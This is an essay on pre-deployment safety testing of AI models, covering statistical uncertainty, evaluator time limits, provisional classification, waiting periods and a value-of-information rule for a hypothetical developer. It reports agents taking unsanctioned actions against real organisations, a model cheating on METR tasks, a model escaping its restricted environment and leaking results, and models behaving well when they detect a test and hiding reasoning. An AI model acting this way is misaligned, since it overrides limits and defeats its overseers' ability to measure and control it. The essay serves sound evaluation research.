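In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, to compare an existing one with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* calls this a routine evaluation. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, a rate of 8.2% (95% range about 4.5% to 14%).

That range assumes 122 independent runs of one system under one set of conditions, and AISI's runs were nothing like that. Splitting them by model changes the picture:

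| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

No model in the evaluation had a rate close to 8.2%. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the overall figure would have gone up without any change in the models. The clean record of the other five isn't very reassuring either, because they had fewer than nine runs each on average. After nine clean runs, a model could still misbehave 28% of the time. (The 3/n shortcut gives 33%, since it overstates the bound when n is small.)

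In some runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This may have led some agents to break the rules, though others broke them with correct instructions. AISI also gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the rates don't apply to the versions that the public can use.

Nor were the runs independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused, so one bad run made others more likely. Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective number of runs:

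n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs in a related group and ρ is the correlation between them. AISI hasn't published a value for ρ. If the runs had come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the 122 runs would carry as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the range would widen to roughly 3% to 20%. The evaluation is good evidence that the behaviour can happen, and AISI itself says it can't yet tell how likely it is elsewhere.

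### Errors that more runs won't reduce

If a test is biased by an amount B, its expected squared error is

B² + p(1 − p)/n

where p is the rate that the test would settle on after endless runs. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose Tern 2 would break in 30% of the time with the memory that customers will give it, but only 12% of the time in the old harness. Fifty runs in the old harness would give a range of about 6% to 24%, and the managers would at least know that they were unsure. Five thousand runs would give about 11% to 13%. Tern would then be confident that the model was below the 20% threshold, and it would be wrong.

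Testing more tasks doesn't fix this either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings agree across harnesses. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, with wide uncertainty around the lower figure. On the second benchmark, changing the harness could change which model looked best. Tern can avoid part of the problem by testing in the harness it plans to sell, and can get some idea of the remaining error by having a second team try to beat the first team's score.

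To cover missing scenarios, Tern would need to add scenarios rather than repeat the ones it has. If it runs each of three scenarios 100 times, the 1% bound from those 300 runs applies only to those three situations. Running 100 scenarios three times each would cover much more of what customers might do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results carry over to settings outside the test.

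A model can produce a clean record by recognising the test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of ordinary runs but behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test, which it does 90% of the time. Tern would see failures in 0.5% of its test runs. There is a 22% chance that 300 runs would all be clean, and Tern would then put the failure rate below 1% when customers would experience 5%. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. More realistic tests would help, but they take time to build, and a rapid test leaves little time for that.

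### Three readings for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts, as METR (2026) reports:

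| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven working weeks. A developer with a danger threshold of one 40-hour week would have cleared the model based on the first estimate but stopped it based on either of the other two.

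Each rule is defensible but has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure keeps the results comparable with those of older models, but it assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have done the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skill it may not have shown. Leaving the attempts out removed all of METR's data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

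The range of 5 to 40 hours excludes the other two estimates. It accounts for chance variation under one scoring rule but not for uncertainty about which rule to use. Running the same tasks again would mostly have produced more cheating. To get a better measurement, METR would have had to close the loopholes or reword the tasks, and it suspects that wording affects how often models cheat.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. When the fresh measurement failed, then, METR relied partly on a pattern in stored results. That was sensible, though the trend would have been a poor guide if Sol had been a large jump. The cheating that undermined the test is also evidence about Sol's propensities.

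### When the test does the harm

To find out the most a model can do, evaluators remove its filters and give it an attacker's tools, which also makes an accident more dangerous. AISI had given agents internet access in July mainly so that they could download the tools they needed. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations the same month, after its models reached real organisations during testing.

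AISI now plans to require a reason for every grant of internet access, to monitor evaluations as they run, and to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Tern needs similar precautions before it gives Tern 2 command access, even in a ten-day test. Tern 2 could score lower on a closed practice network if it can't download software it would normally use, so Tern should install the likely tools before the first run.

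## What time pressure does to an assessment

Tern's managers set the release date before anyone knew how long Tern 2 would take to test. Most evaluators work to a deadline like this, and when time runs short they leave something out. How much anyone can trust a fresh assessment depends on what they left out and whether the developer accounted for it.

### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test o3, which it was about to release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounts that people involved complained of less thorough tests and too few resources, and that OpenAI reportedly wanted to keep pace with its competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company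 had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. (Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, gives the same contrast, but from the same newspaper report.)

Automation can account for only part of such a cut. If people need a time H for the work that only they can do, and machines need a time M for the rest, the whole assessment takes

T = H + M/s

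where s is the factor by which automation speeds up the machines' share. However large s becomes, T can't fall below H. A cut from six months to 15 days is a cut of about 92%, so automation alone could achieve it only if human work had filled no more than about 8% of the original six months. That seems unlikely for GPT-4, which outside experts probed by hand. OpenAI could also have saved time by reusing tasks and methods from earlier models, which is a perfectly good reason for a shorter test.

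The contrast between six months and a few days is also less exact than it sounds. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but that OpenAI didn't state how long they had access. For o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini, METR reported three weeks of work, while OpenAI's system card gave the figure as 15 days.

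The table shows other periods from the same collection, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and some spot checks. The last column gives the largest number of weekdays each period could contain.

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | 5 |
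| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

Many developers don't disclose these periods, so those in the table may not be typical. Some evaluators apparently get longer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said its longest continuous outside access to Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4. Neither company named its evaluators, so the answers are hard to check.

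Under the EU Code (Samwald et al.), evaluation teams should have enough time to design, adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Every period in the table is shorter. METR came closest with GPT-5, while AISI had three business days with Opus 4.6. Because the 20 days are an example, a developer could defend a shorter period for a familiar test. Developers' own staff may also have had longer than the outside evaluators.

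Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar period. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus quotes Hassabis's proposal that developers share models with a standards body "up to 30 days before release". That is at most about 21 weekdays.

The Code is more flexible about reporting deadlines. A developer may send the AI Office its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report has to justify the decision to proceed and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape. But the developer still has to complete the full assessment before release, so the extension gives evaluators no extra time. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may have the developer's reasons for releasing a model but not the detailed test results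 that support them.

Three or four weeks is a long time in this market. Epoch AI found that the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, lasted a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Twenty business days is more than half of that, and Tern's eight-week assessment would have taken longer than the median lead. If the AI Office receives a report three weeks late, a leading model may already be over 40% of the way through its lead.

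Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to attract customers, investors and researchers with a better model. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A developer that shortens its testing can therefore give competitors a reason to shorten theirs.

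### What evaluators leave out

A team short of time can usually still run its automated tests. It is more likely to skip work that needs specialists, careful reading or a finished model.

Fine-tuning for elicitation is an obvious step to cut when time is short, because it requires building a dataset, training the model on it and testing the result. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had run them only on older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned that the earlier GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The omission could be due to cost as well as haste. Either way, readers of the report can't tell how much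 ability the testers failed to bring out.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Another team might have produced a hurried score, and readers would have found it harder to see that the testers had too little time.

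Extra staff can make up for some of the lost time. Microsoft had more than 70 experts assess GPT-5 over several weeks, although it is also OpenAI's largest investor. A team that size can try many lines of attack at once, but it can't shorten a trial in which each volunteer needs three weeks to learn a laboratory technique.

Direct evidence about transcripts, the full records of what a model did in each run, is harder to find. An outsider can see that a score is missing but not that nobody read the runs behind it. A program that checks only final answers might well have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. If 10% of runs contain something alarming, the chance that five samples include at least one of them is

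1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Tern would have to read 29 transcripts to raise the chance to 95%. At 40 minutes each, that would take one member of staff about 19 hours, or more than two of Tern's ten days.

Retesting the final version often conflicts with the schedule. Outside evaluators need a model well before release, but developers may keep training it until shortly before launch, so evaluators often receive a *checkpoint*, a version saved during training. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A former OpenAI employee told the *Financial Times* that testing checkpoints instead of the released model was bad practice, while OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. That may usually be true, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that a little further training can greatly change a model's behaviour.

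Developers can avoid this problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of GPT-5. xAI said it had released the same version that went through the last round of tests.

Most of these omissions make a model look safer than it is. Weak elicitation lowers its measured ability, and bad behavior goes unnoticed when nobody reads the transcripts. A developer that has to hurry should therefore widen its safety margin. The Code similarly calls for a margin that allows for under-elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

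### Behaviour that appears only in long runs

Short tests miss some failures even when evaluators do everything well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring, the model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published results it had been told to share only inside the company. In another it got past a security check through a series of steps. OpenAI warns that each step in such a series can look acceptable if nobody considers where the steps are leading. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after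 incidents like these.

An evaluator who had stopped the first run after half an hour would have recorded that the restrictions held. More half-hour runs would probably have given the same answer. Suppose the model has a constant chance λ of misbehaving in each hour of work. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in L hours is

1 − e^(−λL)

With λ at 1% per hour, the chance is 63% for either one 100-hour run or fifty separate two-hour runs taken together, so Tern could safely replace the long run with short ones and finish in an afternoon.

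But the risk may increase as a run goes on. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. If the chance of misbehaviour is zero for the first ten hours and 1% per hour after that, the 100-hour run still has a 59% chance of revealing it. Fifty two-hour runs have no chance of revealing it, and adding more wouldn't help. Long runs can take place side by side, but each lasts just over four days. Since Tern also needs several days to rebuild its break-in exercise, it has time for only one round. If that round reveals a fault, Tern can't fix it and repeat the test before the release date.

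OpenAI used the failures it had seen to write new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, gave users a clearer view of long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It checked the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

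OpenAI gives no failure rates, and a replay tests only for known faults, so its account is better evidence that the earlier tests missed something than that the new safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and that developers should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause it.

That approach works only if the harm stays within the limited group. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited them. This leak did little damage, but OpenAI couldn't reverse it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who never boarded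 it.

### Provisional classification

When time runs out before the evidence is clear, a developer still has to classify the model. Under *provisional classification*, the developer treats the model as dangerous, and applies the safeguards this requires, until tests show that the model is below the danger threshold. An ordinary rule would instead treat it as safe enough until a test shows that it has crossed the threshold.

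The two rules disagree whenever the uncertainty range includes the threshold. If Tern 2 broke 6 times out of 50, its score would be 12%, below the 20% threshold, but its uncertainty range would include the threshold. A manager who looked only at the score would treat the model as below the threshold. Under provisional classification, Tern would have to apply the stronger safeguards, perhaps by selling only to customers whose identity it had checked, until a larger planned test brought the whole range below the threshold.

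A very short test can't clear a model under this rule. Even with no successes in ten attempts, the upper end of the range is about 28%. Tern would need at least 16 attempts without a success to bring the upper end below 20%. Testing less therefore no longer helps a developer avoid safeguards.

OpenAI has used this approach several times. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In both cases OpenAI could launch under the stronger safeguards without first determining what the model could do.

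With GPT-6 Astra, the doubt was about the highest level. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability, and designated the model Critical on 1 September. The 17 business days between the announcement and the designation are close to the Code's example. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before strengthening its controls, a model that turned out to be Critical would have spent those weeks under weaker ones. One case can't show how often such suspicions prove correct, and a developer that classified every model this way would needlessly inconvenience many legitimate users.

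Provisional classification is also much easier to apply to capabilities than to propensities. A developer that is unsure whether a model can hack can filter requests for hacking, but it has no equally simple remedy if it is unsure whether the model behaves well only when it notices a test. Rodriguez says that Astra could tell it was in a test around half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. She also says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If so, OpenAI was cautious about Astra's capabilities but gave it the benefit of the doubt on its behavior.

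### A fixed waiting period before internal use

Tests that finish just before a public release come too late to protect against risks that arise while the model is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could act against its developer's intentions, and that thieves could steal its weights even if the company only stores it. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely to its own staff.

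Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum. Before a developer uses a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing, it would have to

1. calculate a *hash* of the checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights,
2. file the hash with an auditor, and
3. test the checkpoint for a fixed number of calendar days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.

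The wait would apply to a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A minimum level of capability would exclude harmless models. A developer that wrongly claimed its model fell outside the rule would face a penalty. Wang expects the wait to grow because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, for example when they work for a long time, keep memories or operate in large groups.

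Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a developer cannot test one version and use another. Even a safety fix therefore needs its own waiting period, so Wang includes an emergency exception. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as countering a harmful model that is causing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission. These limits are sensible, but the exception would still mean using the least tested model in a crisis, when its mistakes might be hardest to notice.

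Developers could keep training during the wait. Wang considered also blocking training of the next checkpoint, but decided that developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. A company that submitted a checkpoint every week under a ten-day rule would have a newly cleared one every week after the first wait, though its staff would be working with a model at least ten days old.

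A waiting period does little to slow AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait before each new AI system could be used for AI research postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers in the forecast kept working with the best system already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

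Gould and Bostock were responding to Anthropic's chief executive, who wants waiting periods for a different purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days to slow the cycle in which AI systems help to build better ones, although Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. His plan would stop a much more capable model from helping to develop its successors but would exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Wang's rule would also stop staff from using the model for ordinary work. The objection that the delay would be small has some merit against Amodei's plan, but for a rule meant to give evaluators time, a small delay is closer to an advantage, because it suggests that testing would slow progress very little.

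Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that waits on this scale are far too short, and that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years and probably an international agreement. If he is right, days of testing cannot establish that a far more capable model is safe, though they could still catch faults like those in OpenAI's long-running model.

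Enforcement is another difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and so is exempt from its 14-day wait. Wang's auditor would at least have an independent record of when each wait began. But a hash can't show whether an engineer used the checkpoint during the wait, so the auditor would also need the company's usage logs.

As an alternative to a fixed number of days, Wang lists waiting until a model meets a stated condition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a system, in which a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by staff, and again before it reaches customers. The review can take longer for an unfamiliar model than for a familiar one. But the company that wants to use the model also decides when the evidence is good enough, and a deadline can influence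 that decision. A fixed minimum protects the evaluators' time even when managers are impatient.

Protecting internal testing time could also stop developers from focusing their caution on the public launch. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company's staff can use the model during the delay, before evaluators have finished testing it.

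Wang's starting figure of ten days is probably too low for the models that worry her most. Ten calendar days contain at most eight weekdays, less than half of the Code's example. If a model is meant to work for a week at a time, its evaluators could complete one round of full-length runs in ten days, with three days left to read the transcripts, fix any faults and test the fixes.

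## A rule for choosing between reuse, a quick test, a full assessment and holding back

Tern's managers would learn more about Tern 2 if they waited longer, but while they wait, the company loses sales and customers go without a possibly useful product. The managers need a way to tell when better evidence is worth the delay.

### When a test is worth its cost

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) showed how to put a price on evidence. The *value of information* is the average improvement it brings to a decision. If a manager would do the same thing whatever a test showed, the test is worth nothing for that decision, however accurate it is.

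In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this idea to computer programs that have to decide how long to think before they act. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises part of their book and gives the value of a computation S as

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

Δ(S) is the gain from acting on the computation's result instead of taking the action that already looked best, and TC(|S|) is the value lost to the time the computation takes. The program keeps computing until no computation has a positive value, and then it acts. A developer can treat tests the same way.

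Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about companies that evaluate AI agents already in use. They prove, within a simple mathematical model, that evaluation has a cost and no benefit if the company's repairs cannot depend on the findings. Tern's managers should therefore write down what they will do after a pass and after an alarm before they order the test. If they would release Tern 2 on the planned date in both cases, they should either change the plan or skip the test.

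### The cost of each option

The rule needs six quantities:

- p is the probability that the model's risk exceeds the danger threshold, given the stored results.
- L is the loss if the developer deploys such a model.
- W is the cost of holding the model back.
- D is the cost of a test, including the delay.
- s is the test's *detection rate*, the chance that it raises an alarm about a dangerous model.
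- f is its *false-alarm rate*, the chance that it raises an alarm about an acceptable one.

If Tern reuses the stored results and deploys, its expected cost is pL. If it holds the model back, the cost is W. If it runs a test, deploys after a pass and holds back after an alarm, the expected cost is

D + p(1 − s)L + [ps + (1 − p)f]W

Tern pays D whatever happens. It loses L if the model is dangerous and the test misses the danger, which has probability p(1 − s). Tern pays W after any alarm, true or false, and the probability of an alarm is in the square brackets. Tern should choose the cheapest option.

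The formula assumes that holding back removes all the risk, which isn't true if staff keep using the model inside the company. It also leaves out the harm a test itself can do.

### Invented figures for Tern 2

Suppose L is 1,000 and W is 30, in units of $100,000. The quick test has D = 3, s = 0.7 and f = 0.1. The full assessment has D = 20, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. All these figures are invented. They give the following expected costs, with the cheapest option in bold:

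| Option | Formula | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 8% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 1,000p | **5.0** | 20.0 | 80.0 | 150.0 |
| Quick test | 6 + 318p | 7.6 | **12.4** | 31.4 | 53.7 |
| Full assessment | 21.5 + 77p | 21.9 | 23.0 | **27.7** | 33.1 |
| Hold back | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | **30.0** |

Reuse is cheapest when p is below about 0.9%, the quick test from there to 6.4%, and the full assessment from 6.4% to 11%. Above 11%, Tern should hold the model back without further testing.

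Suppose the managers start at p = 2%. The quick test then costs 7.6 less than reuse. If Tern 2 passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 0.006 / 0.888 ≈ 0.7%

That is in the range where deploying has the lowest expected loss. An alarm raises p to 0.014/0.112 = 12.5%, where holding back has the lowest expected loss. The quick test is worth running because its two results lead to different decisions.

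At the same starting point, the full assessment costs more than it could save, even with better testers. It costs 20 whatever the result, and a perfect test would save only 19.4, because Tern would still have to hold the model back in the 2% of cases where it was dangerous.

Doctors have used this kind of rule since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient, test first, or do neither. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain that a test helps only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, and that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile even then. Cost also narrows the range for Tern's quick test. If the test were free and the only one available, it would be worth running from 0.4% to 8.5%, but at a cost of 3, only from 0.9% to 7.5%.

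The formula covers only one test at a time. At p = 5%, the quick test costs 21.9, but Tern could lower that to 16.9 by planning to run a second, independent quick test if the model passes the first. Tern can work out such sequences by hand because it has only two tests to choose from. Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable in general, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), though programs that look only one step ahead still do better than programs that don't weigh their computations at all.

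The managers also can't keep using 2% indefinitely. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants, and found that its reliability changed even between recorded updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast from an old evaluation was as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update. That figure is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts. Under some simplifying assumptions, they put the best interval between evaluations at

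h* = √(2c/(κq))

where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ is the cost of being uncertain and q is the speed at which reliability drifts. If the drift is four times as fast, the company should evaluate twice as often.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Tern needs a *positive control* to estimate s: a model it knows to be dangerous in the relevant way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. She argues that without that number, nobody can judge how much evidence a clean result provides. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but her argument relies on ordinary probability and is easy to check.

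Tern could train 20 versions of its models to break into networks, then run the quick test on each. If the test flagged 14 of them, the estimate of s would be 70%, with a 95% range of about 48% to 85%. That is precise enough, because at p = 2% the quick test beats reuse whenever s is above 31%. But the estimate will be too high if Tern 2 recognises tests and behaves well in them, while the 20 versions do not.

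The false-alarm rate matters just as much. Kaur gives the example of an attack method that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. Despite this high success rate, its result doesn't change p.

Kaur also works out how strong a clean result has to be before a developer should deploy. It must multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by no more than

τ = 1/(R × O₀)

where R is the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O₀ is the odds before the test. Take a regulator who sets R at 100 and starts from even odds. The clean result must cut the odds by a factor of 100. If a dangerous model would fail on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the failure rates are a hundred times lower, it takes about 92,000.

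Good stored evidence reduces the amount of testing needed. If it has brought p down to 2%, the regulator only has to halve the odds, and 142 clean prompts are enough. This is the best argument for combining a stored assessment with a quick test, but it holds only if their errors don't overlap.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose Tern checks its spring assessment and its quick test on 80 dangerous models. The spring assessment catches 50 of them. The quick test catches the same 50 and 6 more, a detection rate of 56 in 80, or 70%. But the spring assessment had already ruled out the first 50, so Tern would never have considered deploying them. The quick test catches only 6 of the 30 models that the spring assessment missed, so s is 0.2 for a model that has passed the spring assessment.

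With s = 0.2, the quick test's expected cost becomes 6 + 803p. At p = 2% this is 22.1, compared with 20 for reuse, so the test is no longer worth running. A pass would lower p only to 1.8%. The test is not the cheapest option at any value of p. Tern would do better to deploy at once if p is below about 2.3%, run the full assessment if p is between 2.3% and 11%, and hold the model back if p is above 11%.

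A quick test can inherit a blind spot because its designers save time by copying the old harness, scenarios and scoring. AI judges are another likely source of blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Using the formula that statisticians apply to related test runs, Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. These were language exercises, so the figures may not hold for judges used to detect dangerous behaviour, but they are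 a good reason not to treat nine matching verdicts as nine independent pieces of evidence.

Using judges from several providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that their errors are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. Adding a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and cheaper, faster decision models tend to make errors on the same cases, so combining them brought only small gains. Judges' errors can also favour the model under test. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

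*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to detect a mistake that every judge makes from the judges' scores alone. Tern therefore needs evidence from outside the panel, such as human reviews of a sample of transcripts, including some that all the judges passed.

Tern should therefore build its quick test around what the spring assessment left out, which was memory, command access and long tasks, and have a different team write the scenarios. It should also estimate s using dangerous models that the spring assessment missed. A crude test that catches 40% of those models is more useful to Tern than a polished one that catches 20%.

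### When nobody knows the probability

For a new capability, p = 2% may be little more than a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testing before deployment cannot reveal every way a model may fail, and a developer can hardly assign a probability to a failure that nobody has imagined. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

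A developer can still compare the options over a range of probabilities. Suppose Tern's advisers agree only that p is between 0.1% and 20%. The last column of the table uses *regret*, the extra cost of an option compared with the best choice at the true probability.

| Option | Cost at p = 0.1% | Cost at p = 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 1.0 | 200.0 | 170.0 |
| Quick test | 6.3 | 69.6 | 39.6 |
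| Full assessment | 21.6 | 36.9 | 20.6 |
| Hold back | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |

Managers who want to limit their worst possible loss should hold the model back, since they can then lose no more than 30, while those who want to limit their regret should order the full assessment. Reuse is a poor choice for either goal.

These methods don't need a single value for p, but they depend heavily on the ends of the range. If Tern's advisers could rule out anything above 5%, the quick test would be the better choice by both standards. The advisers would therefore be debating the upper limit of p, which may be easier to settle than its exact value. They may never agree that p is 2%, but still agree that they can't rule out 20% for an agent with new tools.

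### Catastrophic and irreversible losses

If L is 100,000 instead of 1,000, reuse is the best choice only when p is below about 0.009%, and holding back is the best choice when p is above about 0.17%. At p = 2%, even a pass in the full assessment would not justify a release, because it would lower p only to about 0.11% and Tern would need it to reach 0.03%. For failures this serious, the usual tests may be too weak to support deployment whatever they find. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for very rare harms, because no test set of a realistic size can rule them out.

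If L is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss from deployment infinite, so the rule forbids every release, careful or reckless. People who include extinction in such a calculation have to choose a finite value for L or set a separate limit on the probability of extinction.

The formula also treats a loss as something that can be compensated. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that catastrophic harm from AI may be irreversible. Holding back is usually reversible, since Tern can release the model next month if new evidence is reassuring. W should therefore be the cost of waiting until the next decision, which is often much smaller than the cost of abandoning the product. Entering all of Tern 2's expected profit as W will make early release look far better than it is.

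### Who pays for a mistake

So far L has included everyone's losses. But when an attacker uses Tern 2 to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Suppose Tern expects to pay a tenth of L, through lawsuits and lost customers, but all of D and W. Then reuse costs Tern 100p and the quick test costs it 6 + 48p. At p = 2% those are 2 and about 7, so Tern would skip a test that saves society 7.6. Tern would keep skipping the test until p reached 11.5%, and by then society would be better off if Tern held the model back.

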